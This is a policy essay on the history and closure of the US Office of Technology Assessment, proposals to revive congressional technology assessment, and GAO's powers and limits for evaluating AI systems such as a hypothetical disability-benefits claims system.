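*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* required every executive department and agency to give OTA the information it asked for. Companies had no such duty, so if one refused to hand over documents, the board had to vote to issue a subpoena, a legally binding order. This took a majority of seven votes, and each party had six, so a subpoena needed support from both parties. In the benefits case, OTA would have been entitled to the agency's files but would have needed those seven votes to force the company to produce its test results.

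The act also says that the office "shall not, itself, operate any laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities". This ban had little effect on OTA's work, which consisted of reading research, visiting laboratories and questioning experts, but it would matter a good deal for AI. Congress closed OTA by ending its funding and never repealed the act, so it could reopen the office by funding it again and appointing a new board and advisory council. The ban would still apply unless Congress also amended the act.

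The act does not define a test facility. An analyst who types questions into a commercial chatbot is probably not operating one. It would be much harder to defend a cluster of computers on which OTA staff ran copies of a model, examined its internal workings or tried to make it misbehave. The subpoena power might not help either, because it covers witnesses and "books, papers, and documents". The board could probably demand test reports and logs, but it is less clear that it could demand the use of a working model.

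Because the ban covers only what OTA does "itself", the office could pay someone else to run the tests. The act lets it sign contracts with universities, companies and government agencies, and borrow staff from the executive branch. But the contractor would need access to the model, and OTA would need people who could tell whether the tests had been done well. If OTA hired a government laboratory, Congress would again be relying on the executive for its evidence. Congress could avoid these problems by deleting the one-sentence ban from the act, and members now drafting bills to restore the office could include that change.

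### The missile defence paper

OTA's best-known test of independence began in March 1983, when President Reagan called for research into a defence against nuclear missiles. OTA expected members of Congress to ask about it, so it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist and former employee, to study whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could destroy Soviet missiles. That November two senators, the Republican Larry Pressler and the Democrat Paul Tsongas, asked for the results before a hearing the following April.

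Carter had full access to classified material for *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), but found that well-known physics was enough to support the main conclusions. A missile is easiest to destroy while its engines are burning, because it is very hot and has not yet released its warheads. The American MX missile burned for about three minutes. Studies for the Defense Department showed that a missile of about the same size could burn for less than one minute if it carried 25 per cent less. It would also finish burning inside the atmosphere, where some beam weapons cannot reach. The Soviet Union could therefore take away most of the defenders' time by accepting a modest cut in what its missiles carried.

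Carter concluded from this and other countermeasures that a near-perfect defence was too remote for the public to expect or the government to base its policy on. He discussed more limited defences separately and acknowledged that most of the proposed systems existed only on paper.

On June 4, 1984, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw the paper, which the department said contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside experts. They advised against withdrawing it, and OTA kept it in print. Four years later, the OTA manager responsible for the paper told Reppert that its findings had become "the conventional wisdom" and that the Pentagon's missile defence organisation would agree with them.

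An office that depended on the Defense Department for money or staff would have found it much harder to refuse. The outside review is less impressive. Warner objected that all three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence, and Carter thanked one of them, the retired general Glenn Kent, in the paper for his help. The paper also did not go through some of OTA's usual checks. As a background paper, it did not need the board's approval, and it cost $29,700, which was $300 less than the director could spend without asking for approval. OTA sent it to board members on a Monday, and Pressler released it the next day. Many readers then took one contractor's analysis for the official view of a congressional agency.

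Critics also accused OTA of publishing military secrets. Kunkle says the charge did not hold up, but the office largely avoided such disputes afterwards. In March 1984, before the paper appeared, Senator Ted Stevens, the board's vice-chairman, had warned that taking on such partisan issues might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms was still calling its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted".

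Carter could reach a firm judgement without testing anything because the laws of physics limit what any laser or missile can do. An evaluator has no similar laws for predicting how often an AI system will wrongly refuse disability benefit, so they have to run the system or check its past decisions. The ban on test facilities would have made it difficult for OTA to run the system.

### The polygraph study

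The question about the polygraph, or lie detector, was closer to the one in the benefits case because officials wanted to use its results in decisions about people. A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. In 1983 the Reagan administration proposed to use it much more widely on federal employees with access to secrets. Jack Brooks, by then chairman of the House Government Operations Committee, and the committee's senior Republican, Frank Horton, asked OTA whether the test worked.

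The advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) included the president of John E. Reid & Associates, a firm known for its polygraph methods, and an official from a federation of public employees' unions. Two other members, the psychologists David Raskin and David Lykken, had researched competing questioning methods. OTA surveyed federal agencies and found that they had given about 23,000 polygraph tests in 1982, up from about 7,000 in 1973.

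Six earlier reviews of the research had put the polygraph's average accuracy at anywhere from 64 to 98 per cent. OTA examined the original experiments and field studies and found 24 relevant ones that met its minimum scientific standards. Examiners in these studies correctly identified between about 35 and 100 per cent of guilty people. OTA concluded that the polygraph did better than chance in investigations of specific crimes, though with error rates that could be considered significant. It found only four studies relevant to employee screening, all with serious flaws, and none had tested the uses the administration proposed.

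OTA also explained why screening would produce so many false accusations. If one of 1,000 employees is leaking secrets and the test is 99 per cent accurate, it will probably catch the leaker but also flag about 10 of the 999 innocent people. Someone who fails the test has only about a one in eleven chance of being guilty. In the benefits example, the adverse audit finding was more likely to be right, at 47 per cent, because failing systems were more common there than leakers are here.

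Supporters of OTA often link this study to the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which stopped most private employers from using lie detectors on staff and job applicants. The connection is plausible but hard to measure. Brooks and Horton had asked about federal employees, and OTA assessed only the test's scientific validity, while the debate about private employers also covered privacy and ethics. The Congressional Research Service (1985) discussed the intrusion into people's private lives and noted that the polygraph was attractive to employers partly because it cost less than an extensive background search. At 1985 hearings on an earlier bill, Congress heard from the hotel chain Days Inns and from associations of jewellers, drug wholesalers and polygraph examiners, according to the journal *Polygraph* (1985).

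OTA's evidence was relevant to private employers, since many also screened large groups of mostly honest people. Theft at work is more common than espionage, so the numbers would be less extreme. But if one applicant in ten were a thief and the test were 80 per cent accurate, fewer than a third of those who failed would be thieves.

The 1988 act restricted polygraph use by private companies, which OTA had not been asked to study, but exempted government employers. Federal agencies could therefore keep using the polygraph for the kind of screening that OTA had found no good evidence for. The Department of Energy did not stop general polygraph screening of its applicants and staff until October 2006. By then, the National Academy of Sciences had also questioned the test's validity (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

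### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government. The following year Congress ended OTA's funding except for $3.6 million to close the office, which had no money beyond February 1996. In *Bring Back OTA*, Greenberg attributes the decision to "political pique and boastful penny-pinching". Members and later writers have also blamed duplication, slowness, bias and a lack of users.

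Budget cutting explains the timing well. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the House bill, called the closure "legislative rightsizing", and Republicans could show they were serious about cutting everyone else's staff by cutting their own. But it does not explain why Congress closed the office completely, because members could vote for a cheaper version. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving most of OTA's money and analysts into the Congressional Research Service. Henry Hyde, another Republican, said this would cut the budget from $22 million to $15 million and remove 50 of 190 jobs.

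The Congressional Research Service's history says that Houghton's amendment failed, but it quotes a Senate committee report that says the House adopted the transfer. At the time, Sternberg's *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress, Draws From Both Sides* also described the House plan to save OTA. The Senate committee rejected the plan because it feared that a merger would harm the research service.

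The committee's reasons also weaken the charge that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Packard had told the House that several agencies were "doing very much the same thing" as OTA, and members had made that objection since before OTA existed. In 1972 one asked why the audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, could not simply hire a few more people. The Senate committee wrote that the purposes and methods of OTA and the research service were "quite different". The research service answered members' questions quickly, and the audit office mainly examined existing programmes. Senator Daniel Inouye described the audit office's staff as auditors and accountants, "not scientists".

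Events after OTA closed are better evidence than either side's speeches of whether other bodies were already doing its work. If they were, they should have been able to carry on without it. Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for more studies at first, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. The audit office produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, about as many as OTA had completed in a single year.

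The complaint about slowness is better supported. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that OTA's reports too often "came well after the decisions had been made". A Congress lasts two years, so a chair who asked for a full assessment might have lost the post before it arrived. OTA could work faster when it had to. It published the polygraph study nine months after the request, though the administration had already announced its new policy by then. Members had not always wanted speed. Warner reports that under the first director they had complained that OTA produced too many short analyses.

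Accusations of bias followed OTA from the beginning. The journalist Donald Lambro wrote in 1980 that its reports always agreed with Senator Kennedy's views. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* attributes Republicans' later opposition to reviving OTA mainly to a belief that it was biased. That belief is a less convincing explanation for why OTA was closed. Reppert had found in 1988 that OTA had largely overcome conservatives' suspicions, Republicans such as Houghton and Hyde tried to save it, and Packard said that it "has done a good job". The suspicion probably reduced the number of Republicans willing to fight for OTA. It cannot have helped that Gibbons, its director for 14 years, had left in 1993 to become President Clinton's science adviser.

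The Federation of American Scientists mostly blames OTA's closure on lack of demand, saying that "too few members ever used it". OTA's rules made this likely, because any member could ask for a briefing or a background paper, but a full assessment normally went through a committee chair. Republicans had not controlled the House for 40 years, so the new chairs there had never been able to order one themselves. Members who read the reports could not always point to a result. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* concedes that OTA's work only "occasionally" had a clear effect on what Congress did.

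OTA's neutrality may have added to the problem. Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, links experts' behavior to the structure of the institution they serve. A president can reward advisers for loyalty, but power in Congress is divided among parties, chambers and committees, so an agency that pleases one group can easily make enemies in another. Neutrality was therefore the safest strategy for OTA, and Gibbons followed it with some success. But a report that lists the arguments on every side rarely helps any one member win, and members seldom fight for an agency that has never helped them do so. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) similarly says that OTA established its neutrality in the 1980s but failed to distinguish itself from competing agencies.

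Budget cutting and weak demand explain the closure better than the other charges do. The new majority needed something to cut, and few of its members would miss OTA. Brooks had insisted on filling the board with members of Congress so that they would control the office, which should have made the board its strongest defender. But Blair records that the House did not formally appoint its members in 1995, so half the seats were empty when Congress voted to close the office.

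## Proposals to rebuild technology assessment in Congress

Members of Congress began trying to replace the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) a few years after they closed it. The simplest plan is to fund the office again under the 1972 act, which is still law. Other plans would rewrite the act to create a faster office with a new name, enlarge the technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), appoint a science adviser to Congress, or hire more experts for committees. Most of the public argument is about cost and duplication. A legislature that may have to end a delegation of authority also needs to know what each plan's staff could find out without an AI company's help.

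### Attempts from 2001 to 2025

Congress has mostly built up GAO. In 2001 it provided $500,000 for a trial of technology assessment there, and GAO published its first study, on using biometrics for border security, in November 2002. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, cite outside reviewers who thought GAO had done a very good job but doubted that an audit office had the right culture for this work. In 2004 Rush Holt, a Democrat and physicist, and Amo Houghton, the Republican who had tried to save OTA, proposed turning the trial into a permanent centre inside GAO with a bipartisan board like OTA's. The bill failed, perhaps because of its cost. Congress made the trial permanent in fiscal 2008, and in 2019 GAO expanded it into a team of 49 called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA).

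Holt also tried repeatedly to restore OTA's own funding. The best chance came in 2019, when a House committee on modernising Congress unanimously recommended reviving the office and the House's draft budget included $6 million for it. The Senate's version had no money for OTA, and neither did the final act.

The senators had said they wanted to wait for a study that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises on how to run government. Congress had asked whether it needed a separate body for science advice and whether such a body would duplicate existing ones. The academy's report, released that November, did not assess reviving OTA, so it gave the senators no answer on whether to fund the office. The report presumed that STAA would do most of the technology assessment, and recommended strengthening STAA and the Congressional Research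 Service and adding a science adviser to Congress. Graves and Schuman complain that it also left out how to allocate the money.

Support in the House then shrank. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reports that a 2019 bill by Mark Takano, a California Democrat, to rename and update the office had 51 co-sponsors. The next two versions had 31 and 11. The only Republican to co-sponsor any of the three was Elise Stefanik, who backed the 2019 bill. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same $6 million again.

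### The October 2026 bill

On October 29, 2026, Takano introduced H.R. 10946, which would reopen OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Fellow Democrats Sean Casten, Bill Foster and Don Beyer joined him, as did Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had helped write the Great American AI Act. In the sponsors' press release, Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Casten says he can judge energy technologies for himself but not cybersecurity or gene drives. Members would have the same difficulty judging an AI system for themselves.

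According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the office would report on scientific and technical trends of national importance and would have to answer questions within two weeks. It would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave for up to a year from universities, research groups or industry. However, an engineer on leave from an AI company would have a conflict of interest in judging that company's products. The bill does not state a budget.

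The bill also came very late, when the House had about two months left to pass it. Congress had taken no reported action on it by early December. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Neither Will nor the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* mentions new access to companies' systems or a change to the 1972 ban on running laboratories and test facilities. The bill's predecessor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), amended the 1972 act clause by clause but left the ban and the rules on subpoenas unchanged. Several of the provisions Will describes, including the experts on leave, also appear in the 2023 text. If the new bill also keeps the ban and the subpoena rules,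 the office could, with the board's approval, demand documents from a company, but it could not run the company's model in a test facility of its own.

The 2023 bill would also have let any member request an assessment, and the office would have tried to do equal numbers for each party. It would have had to publish the findings of every completed analysis. Party leaders in each chamber would have appointed the board jointly, which would have given the minority a say but also let either leader delay appointments. Empty board seats had already weakened OTA in 1995.

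### The biotechnology commission's drafts

In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it on that field, published two draft bills and invited members to sponsor them. Both bills cover technology in general.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would write STAA into law, so that a future head of GAO could not simply close it. Any member or committee could ask STAA to check a technology assessment or recommendation that the president or an agency had sent to Congress, including its likely results and the alternatives to it. In the disability benefits case, if the benefits agency recommended renewing the claims system, one sceptical member could ask STAA to examine the recommendation, even if the committee chair was happy with it. The act would also let GAO hire AI specialists outside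 the normal civil service rules.

The draft gives STAA no new right to information from companies. It lets STAA take on fellows for up to two years but forbids them to disclose "commercially valuable information" to the public. The draft does not define this phrase, and a company would probably argue that it covers the error rate of its product, which is the figure members most need.

The $13.4 million a year that the draft would authorise also looks small. Graves and Schuman report that STAA expected to spend $15 million on staff alone in fiscal 2020, when it had about 70 people. It now has more than 100. The bill would make the team permanent but fund it at less than it already costs, unless GAO could add money from its general budget.

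The second draft, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, would create the science adviser that the academy recommended. Congressional leaders would choose the adviser for a five-year term from six candidates, three from the Congressional Research Service and three from STAA. The adviser's office would direct members' questions to the right experts, do some research of its own and help committees recruit technical staff. Executive agencies would have to hand over information on request unless a law prohibited it. Companies would not have to, although the monthly briefings for members would include "contributions from leaders in technology industries", from whom members already hear a great deal.

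The adviser would also have less protection than a tenured judge or the head of GAO, because either chamber could remove the adviser by passing a resolution. The majority in one chamber could therefore remove an adviser who embarrassed it, without the other chamber's agreement. The draft is still rough in places. As written, it gives congressional leaders 90 days to carry out the paragraph on removing the adviser, when the deadline is clearly meant for the paragraph on appointing one.

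### More experts on committees

Congress could also hire technical staff for its committees instead of creating new offices. This is the only plan that would put experts alongside the people who write the laws and hold the hearings. Committees can already subpoena companies, so their staff would not need a separate board to approve each subpoena. Kevin Kosar asks in Transformer why Congress relies on the technology industry to supply fellows when it can hire experts itself.

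Committee staff work for the chair or the senior minority member, who can ignore their findings or decline to publish them. Staff also tend to leave when their boss does. A committee might hire two or three AI specialists, who would be good at finding weak points in a company's report but would struggle to re-examine hundreds of benefit claims. Graves and Schuman add that committees have lost influence to party leaders since the 1990s, so the best-informed people might not be the ones making decisions.

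| Plan | Who could ask for a study | Access to government records | Power over companies | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the 1972 act again | Committee chairs, the board or the director | Agencies must provide information | Subpoena, with seven of the board's twelve votes | $6 million in recent requests |
| Congressional Office of Technology | Any member, under the 2023 text | As in the 1972 act, under the 2023 text | As in the 1972 act, under the 2023 text | Not stated |
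| Larger team at GAO | Any member or committee | GAO's existing rights | Nothing new | $13.4 million |
| Science adviser | Any member or committee | Agencies must provide information unless a law forbids it | None | Not stated |
| More committee staff | The committee's own leaders | Through the committee | Committee subpoena | Depends on the number hired |

None of the plans gives staff a right to use a company's model. Of the recent proposals, Wilson's (2026) comes closest to hands-on testing. In testimony to House appropriators, Wilson asked for a fund to let eight of Congress's support agencies experiment with AI tools. The agencies would use these tools for their own work, such as drafting and research, so members would not learn from the experiments whether a benefits system was refusing the wrong people. Some staff might still learn how to test AI.

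### Two weeks or two years

Full assessments by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took 18 months or more, and members of Congress complained that the results arrived too late. A two-week limit on answers addresses that complaint. If the company's report on the claims system arrived in late November, members could have an answer before the law lapsed in December.

The 2023 bill described quick responses as drawing on "existing research and staff expertise", and two weeks rarely leaves time for anything else. An analyst could explain why the accuracy and appeal figures in the company's report prove little. Members would then trust the report less but have no better estimate of how often the system was wrong.

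The Federation of American Scientists expects the new office to provide both fast answers and longer assessments, but with $6 million it would have to choose between them. Transformer puts OTA's final budget at $45 million in today's money, or about $315,000 for each of its 143 permanent posts, including the cost of outside contractors. At that rate, $6 million would pay for 19 posts. If all 19 people only answered questions and spent two weeks on each, they could answer about 475 in a 50-week year. That is fewer than one for each of the 535 voting members of Congress, and it would leave no time for assessments.

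Zach Graves, who wrote the 2020 paper with Schuman, now thinks an equivalent of OTA would cost close to $100 million a year. By the same rough calculation, that would fund more than 300 posts. This is one supporter's estimate, and a smaller office could specialise in AI and leave vaccines and fusion reactors to GAO. Even so, the $6 million request looks more like enough to start an office than to run a working replacement for OTA.

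Graves and Schuman would divide the work between GAO's STAA, which would keep most of OTA's old mission, especially on federal programmes and spending, and a small revived office, which would watch for technologies that Congress had not yet noticed. This would avoid some duplication. It would also leave the benefits system, a federal programme, to GAO, and give the revived office little role in revoking it.

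### Serving every member

Under OTA's rules, the chair of the committee in charge usually had to request a full assessment. A chair who had championed the claims system would have little reason to look for its faults. Letting any member request an assessment would help, because the members with the strongest reason to look for failures are often in the minority party or on another committee. But the office would then receive more requests than it could accept, and whoever chose among them would have much of the power that chairs used to have. The 2023 bill assigned the board to review requests and judge their importance. It also aimed to complete equal numbers of requests from each party, which would protect the minority, though a party could use its share on trivial questions.

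Members have also disagreed about whether the office should make recommendations. The 2023 bill kept OTA's preference for options over recommendations, but let members ask for options for achieving goals they had already chosen. A member who wanted to keep the claims system could ask how to make it safer, and one who wanted to scrap it could ask how to rehire claims officers. This might make the office more useful to both than OTA had been.

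For a vote on revocation, the office could reasonably leave the final decision to members, in line with Christiano's division of labour, but it needs to take a position on the facts. Writing that "some experts believe the error rate is high, while others disagree" would be neutral but of little use. If staff had checked the files and found that one refusal in three was wrong, they could report that without recommending anything.

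### Whether members would use it

Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists argues that a new office needs demand as well as trust, and that demand is harder to secure. She draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who found that advice affects decisions only if it is credible, legitimate and salient, meaning relevant to the decision-maker's needs at the time. Efforts to improve one of these usually weaken another. For example, OTA's balanced panels and long reviews made its reports credible but slow. Goldman thinks OTA earned credibility and legitimacy "but never salience", and that a new office will last only if members of Congress bring it their questions early and keep coming back.

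Goldman's "never" is too strong, since two senators wanted the missile defence paper in time for a hearing, and Graves and Schuman note that OTA received many more requests than it could accept. But those requests came from a small group of committee leaders, and OTA's own staff had suggested many of them. An office can receive more requests than it can handle and still have few supporters when legislators decide its budget. Goldman is persuasive on that narrower point, which favours opening the office to every member, even if its work loses some depth.

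Members of Congress may not have the staff to use more advice. The share of House members' personal staff who worked in Washington fell from 62 per cent in 1985 to 49 per cent in 2005, as offices moved people from policy work to helping constituents. Graves and Schuman therefore call a new technology assessment office necessary but not sufficient.

Relying on members to request studies is a particular problem when Congress may need to revoke a system's authorization. A member who voted for a claims system and praised it in a campaign has little reason to request a study that might show it fails. If studies begin only on request, the office may do the fewest studies of the systems with the most powerful supporters. The law that creates a system could solve this by requiring an evaluation before each renewal.

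AI companies already offer Congress advice, whether or not it asks, and this creates some of the demand for technology assessment. Kate Kohn's *I Want My OTA* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes one of their draft bills. The bill would let the government block an AI model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A member who received that draft would want to know whether anyone can estimate such a risk before a model's release, and the proposed office could give a useful answer in two weeks.

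### The case for leaving things as they are

Opponents of a revival say Congress already has what it needs. GAO told Duffany in September 2025 that it had increased its output and published nearly 40 technology assessments since 2019, about six a year. It also produces two-page explainers, advises members and their staff directly, and has begun an annual report on emerging technologies. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, says its services can meet "almost any" need Congress has in science and technology. Some Republicans also object to spending money on any new agency, or fear that their political opponents would capture it.

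This argument is much stronger than it was in 1995, when Congress closed OTA and no other body took over most of its work. STAA already has staff, methods and a record of finished studies. A new office would need its first years to hire staff, some of them probably from STAA. OTA took most of a decade to win members' trust, and AI is changing too fast for Congress to wait that long. If Congress has only $6 million to spend, adding it to STAA would probably produce more evidence sooner than creating a new office.

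GAO's budget is no safer than OTA's was. In 2025 a House spending bill proposed to cut it by 49 per cent. Gene Dodaro, then the comptroller general, warned that GAO would lose so many staff that it would have to stop work committees had requested and invest less in science and technology. Daniel Schuman, Graves's co-author, wants a separate office with its own line in the budget. This would protect the office from cuts aimed at GAO, but OTA also had its own line, and Congress removed that line in a single year. Still, Congress would find it harder to close two bodies at once, and each could notice the other's mistakes.

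### Evidence for a withdrawal

These offices would mostly produce general advice on how similar systems have performed, what the research shows, and what Congress could do. In the benefits example, members thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the system was failing and would withdraw it only if that chance exceeded 40 per cent. Suppose a technology assessment showed that such systems fail more often than members had assumed, and raised their estimate to 20 per cent. They would still keep the system, but if the audit office then reported a failure, using the same method as before, the chance would rise to 67 per cent, compared with 47 per cent without the assessment. That would justify withdrawal even if the company had raised the threshold to 57 per cent by persuading members that going back to claims officers would cost twice as much. An assessment of the alternatives could also test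 the company's cost estimate.

General advice can make a specific finding more decisive, but someone still has to produce the finding. For disability claims, the larger team at GAO comes closest to being able to do this. It can use the agency's files to run a blind re-check of refusals, so the evidence would not depend on the company. A revived OTA could ask the agency for the same files, but its staff of 19 could not repeat the check for many systems. The science adviser would mostly help by identifying experts to contact.

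None of the plans does much better than the present arrangements when the evidence is in the model instead of the files. OTA's successor could obtain documents but would probably still be under the ban on test facilities. The *Tech FUTURES Act* contains no such ban, so STAA could build a laboratory if it had the money, but it would have no right to test the company's model there. Members who wanted to know why the claims system refused one group of patients more often than another would still have to ask the company.

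## The Government Accountability Office as an evaluator of AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the body working for the US Congress that is best placed to find out whether an AI system works. It has a legal right to government records, and it has a science and technology unit that some members of Congress want to enlarge by law. But its AI reviews have so far mostly examined how agencies manage AI. Since 2025 it has been in conflict with the White House over its authority, its budget and its next head.

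### How a review runs

The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* and the section after it set out GAO's main powers. Either chamber of Congress can order an evaluation of a government programme, and a committee with jurisdiction over the programme can request one. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, can also start one without a request. GAO could therefore review the claims system even if the chair of the committee in charge of disability benefits had championed the system and did not want a review.

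A committee can also ask GAO to assess an evaluation that someone else prepared for an agency, which is a much smaller job than a full review. If the claims company wrote its accuracy report for the benefits agency, GAO could check how the company arrived at 96 per cent.

In a full review, a GAO team agrees on the questions with the committee, collects evidence and sends the agency a draft for comment. The published report usually makes recommendations. Agencies must tell Congress how they have responded, but they may decline to follow the recommendations. Historically, they have carried out about three-quarters of them within four years.

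Congress can make a GAO recommendation mandatory, but often does not. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee that oversees GAO, recently said that waste and fraud had grown worse under the last comptroller general. *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Paul blamed Congress for not acting on GAO's recommendations.

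### The right to see records

Federal agencies must give GAO the information it requires about their activities and finances. If an agency stalls, the comptroller general can write to its head, who has 20 days to respond. GAO can then report the refusal to Congress and the president, wait another 20 days and ask a federal court to order the agency to produce the record. If GAO had written to the head of the benefits agency on November 1, it could not have sued until about December 12. The law behind the claims system lapses that month, so members would probably have to vote before a judge ruled.

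The president or the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, can block a GAO lawsuit for a record by certifying that releasing it would substantially impair the government's work. The record must also fall under one of two exemptions in freedom-of-information law, which mainly cover internal deliberations and law enforcement. GAO cannot sue for records of foreign intelligence activities or records that another statute specifically closes to it.

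Commercial confidentiality is not one of these grounds, so the benefits agency could not refuse to show GAO the system's error rate just because the company considered it a trade secret. GAO would have to protect the figure as carefully as the agency does, but the law does not authorise anyone to withhold it from Congress.

GAO's best-known lawsuit over records failed. In 2001 GAO asked for documents from an energy policy group that Vice President Dick Cheney chaired. According to GAO's 2001 letter on the dispute, Cheney's representatives contested its authority throughout their talks and did not try to compromise. GAO sued, and the comptroller general argued in his reply brief in *Walker v. Cheney* that the law treats the vice president as the head of an agency. A judge dismissed the case in 2002 because the comptroller general lacked standing to bring it, and GAO did not appeal. In 2017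 Congress amended the law to expressly authorise such lawsuits and tell courts to recognise that authority. GAO would now have a better argument, though a court might still refuse to hear the case.

GAO's rights over companies are weaker. It can subpoena a company's records only if a law, or the company's own agreement, already gives it access to them. Federal procurement law gives GAO access for many government contracts, but only to records that directly concern the contract. For the claims system, these would probably include invoices and the test results the company prepared for the agency, but might not include the training data or internal workings of a model that the company also sells to other customers. GAO's subpoenas, like the Office of Technology Assessment's, cover documents and might not let it run the model.

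The benefits agency could avoid much of this problem by using the purchase contract to require the company to log every decision and let GAO test a working copy of the system. A company is more likely to accept such terms while it is competing for the contract than three years later, when the agency depends on its system.

Agencies have recently resisted even GAO's basic right to see their records. GAO reviewed how six agencies had protected their data from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reports that agencies withheld records and that two of them challenged GAO's authority to investigate. GAO could not establish how much access DOGE had to their systems or whether anyone had followed the security rules.

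When an administration disputes GAO's authority in general, an agency's refusal to cooperate with GAO is weak evidence about any particular system, because agencies with sound systems may refuse as well. Members might normally take a refusal as a sign that the agency has something to hide.

### The technology unit and its audit framework

GAO's science and technology unit writes technology assessments and helps other GAO teams with technical questions. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO planned in 2019 to expand the unit to 140 analysts, and the unit now has more than 100 staff.

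In 2021 GAO published a framework for auditing AI, with questions on governance, data, performance and monitoring. For the claims system, an auditor might ask:

| Part of the framework | Question about the claims system | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who in the agency answers for the system, and who can suspend it? | Agency documents and interviews |
| Data | Do the cases that trained the model resemble today's claims? | The company's training records |
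| Performance | How often does the system refuse people who qualify? | A re-check of past claims, or tests of the system |
| Monitoring | Would the agency notice if errors increased next year? | Decision logs and the agency's own checks |

Auditors can assess governance with the methods they use for any other programme. Performance matters most for revocation, but auditors cannot assess it from documents alone unless someone has already measured the errors honestly.

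### What GAO's AI reviews examined

One of GAO's most recent reviews covers AI at the Defense Department. A Senate committee requested it in 2024, in its report on the annual defence bill, and GAO published it as *Artificial Intelligence* on October 14, 2026. Between the request and publication, the department moved its chief AI office a step down the hierarchy and adopted a new strategy that prioritized speed.

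The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO examined examples including automatic target recognition and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. It also looked at how the Pentagon was applying its own principles for responsible AI, for which the Pentagon had drawn up 64 lines of work in 2022. GAO found problems with staffing and with coordination between offices. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts.

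GAO recommended that the chief AI office address its staffing needs and define who does what in its coordinating forum and how often it meets. The department has had less than two months to act on these recommendations. But GAO also suggested that Congress consider requiring the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI issues, so at least some of those remain undone.

GAO relied heavily on the department's guidance and its officials' statements. Its findings about staff positions and meetings would have been the same whether the target recognition software was excellent or dangerous. Those findings are still useful to Congress because an office with three people is unlikely to discover many failures, so a lack of reported failures from that office should not reassure members.

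GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment from the following month, draws on literature, agency documents, interviews and a meeting of experts that lasted several days. GAO did not test any AI tools for it. The assessment describes an attacker with little skill who used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into several devices. It also reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence. An auditor checking a vendor's claims would therefore have to devise a test and defend it against the vendor's objections.

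The assessment lists 16 policy options, not recommendations, so GAO cannot count how many of them agencies carry out. Two of the options would make it easier to withdraw an AI system. One is to keep a fallback, such as manual procedures, for critical work in case the AI fails. The other is to maintain employees' skills in the methods they already use. If the benefits agency had kept enough claims officers to halve the loss from withdrawing a sound system, members would need to be only 25 per cent sure of failure before acting, instead of 40 per cent.

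Neither of these reviews independently measures how well an AI system works. GAO could measure some systems without access to the model, and no law bars it from running test facilities, as the 1972 act does for the Office of Technology Assessment. It already runs undercover tests of other government systems. In 2014 its investigators used 12 invented identities to apply online or by telephone for subsidised health insurance, and the federal marketplace approved 11 of the applications.

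GAO could send invented claims to the disability system in the same way. It could submit pairs of claims that describe equally severe disabilities but name a common illness in one and a rare illness in the other. GAO could then learn whether the system treats them differently, but not why. National audit offices in other countries have gone further in examining the algorithms themselves.

### The dispute over GAO's authority

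GAO's conflict with the White House began over spending. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel money that Congress has approved must ask Congress first, and may withhold the money for up to 45 days while Congress decides. Five days before the fiscal year ended in September 2026, President Trump asked to cancel $810 million. The House was in recess, so it could not vote before the money expired.

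Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reports GAO's position that the Impoundment Control Act requires the government to make the money available unless Congress passes a bill cancelling it. The White House replied that the act does not expressly forbid a cancellation request so late in the year. In 2025 the Supreme Court had let the administration cancel more than $4 billion in foreign aid in a similar way. The court said the administration had made a sufficient case that the act barred the lawsuit against it, but that this was not a final ruling.

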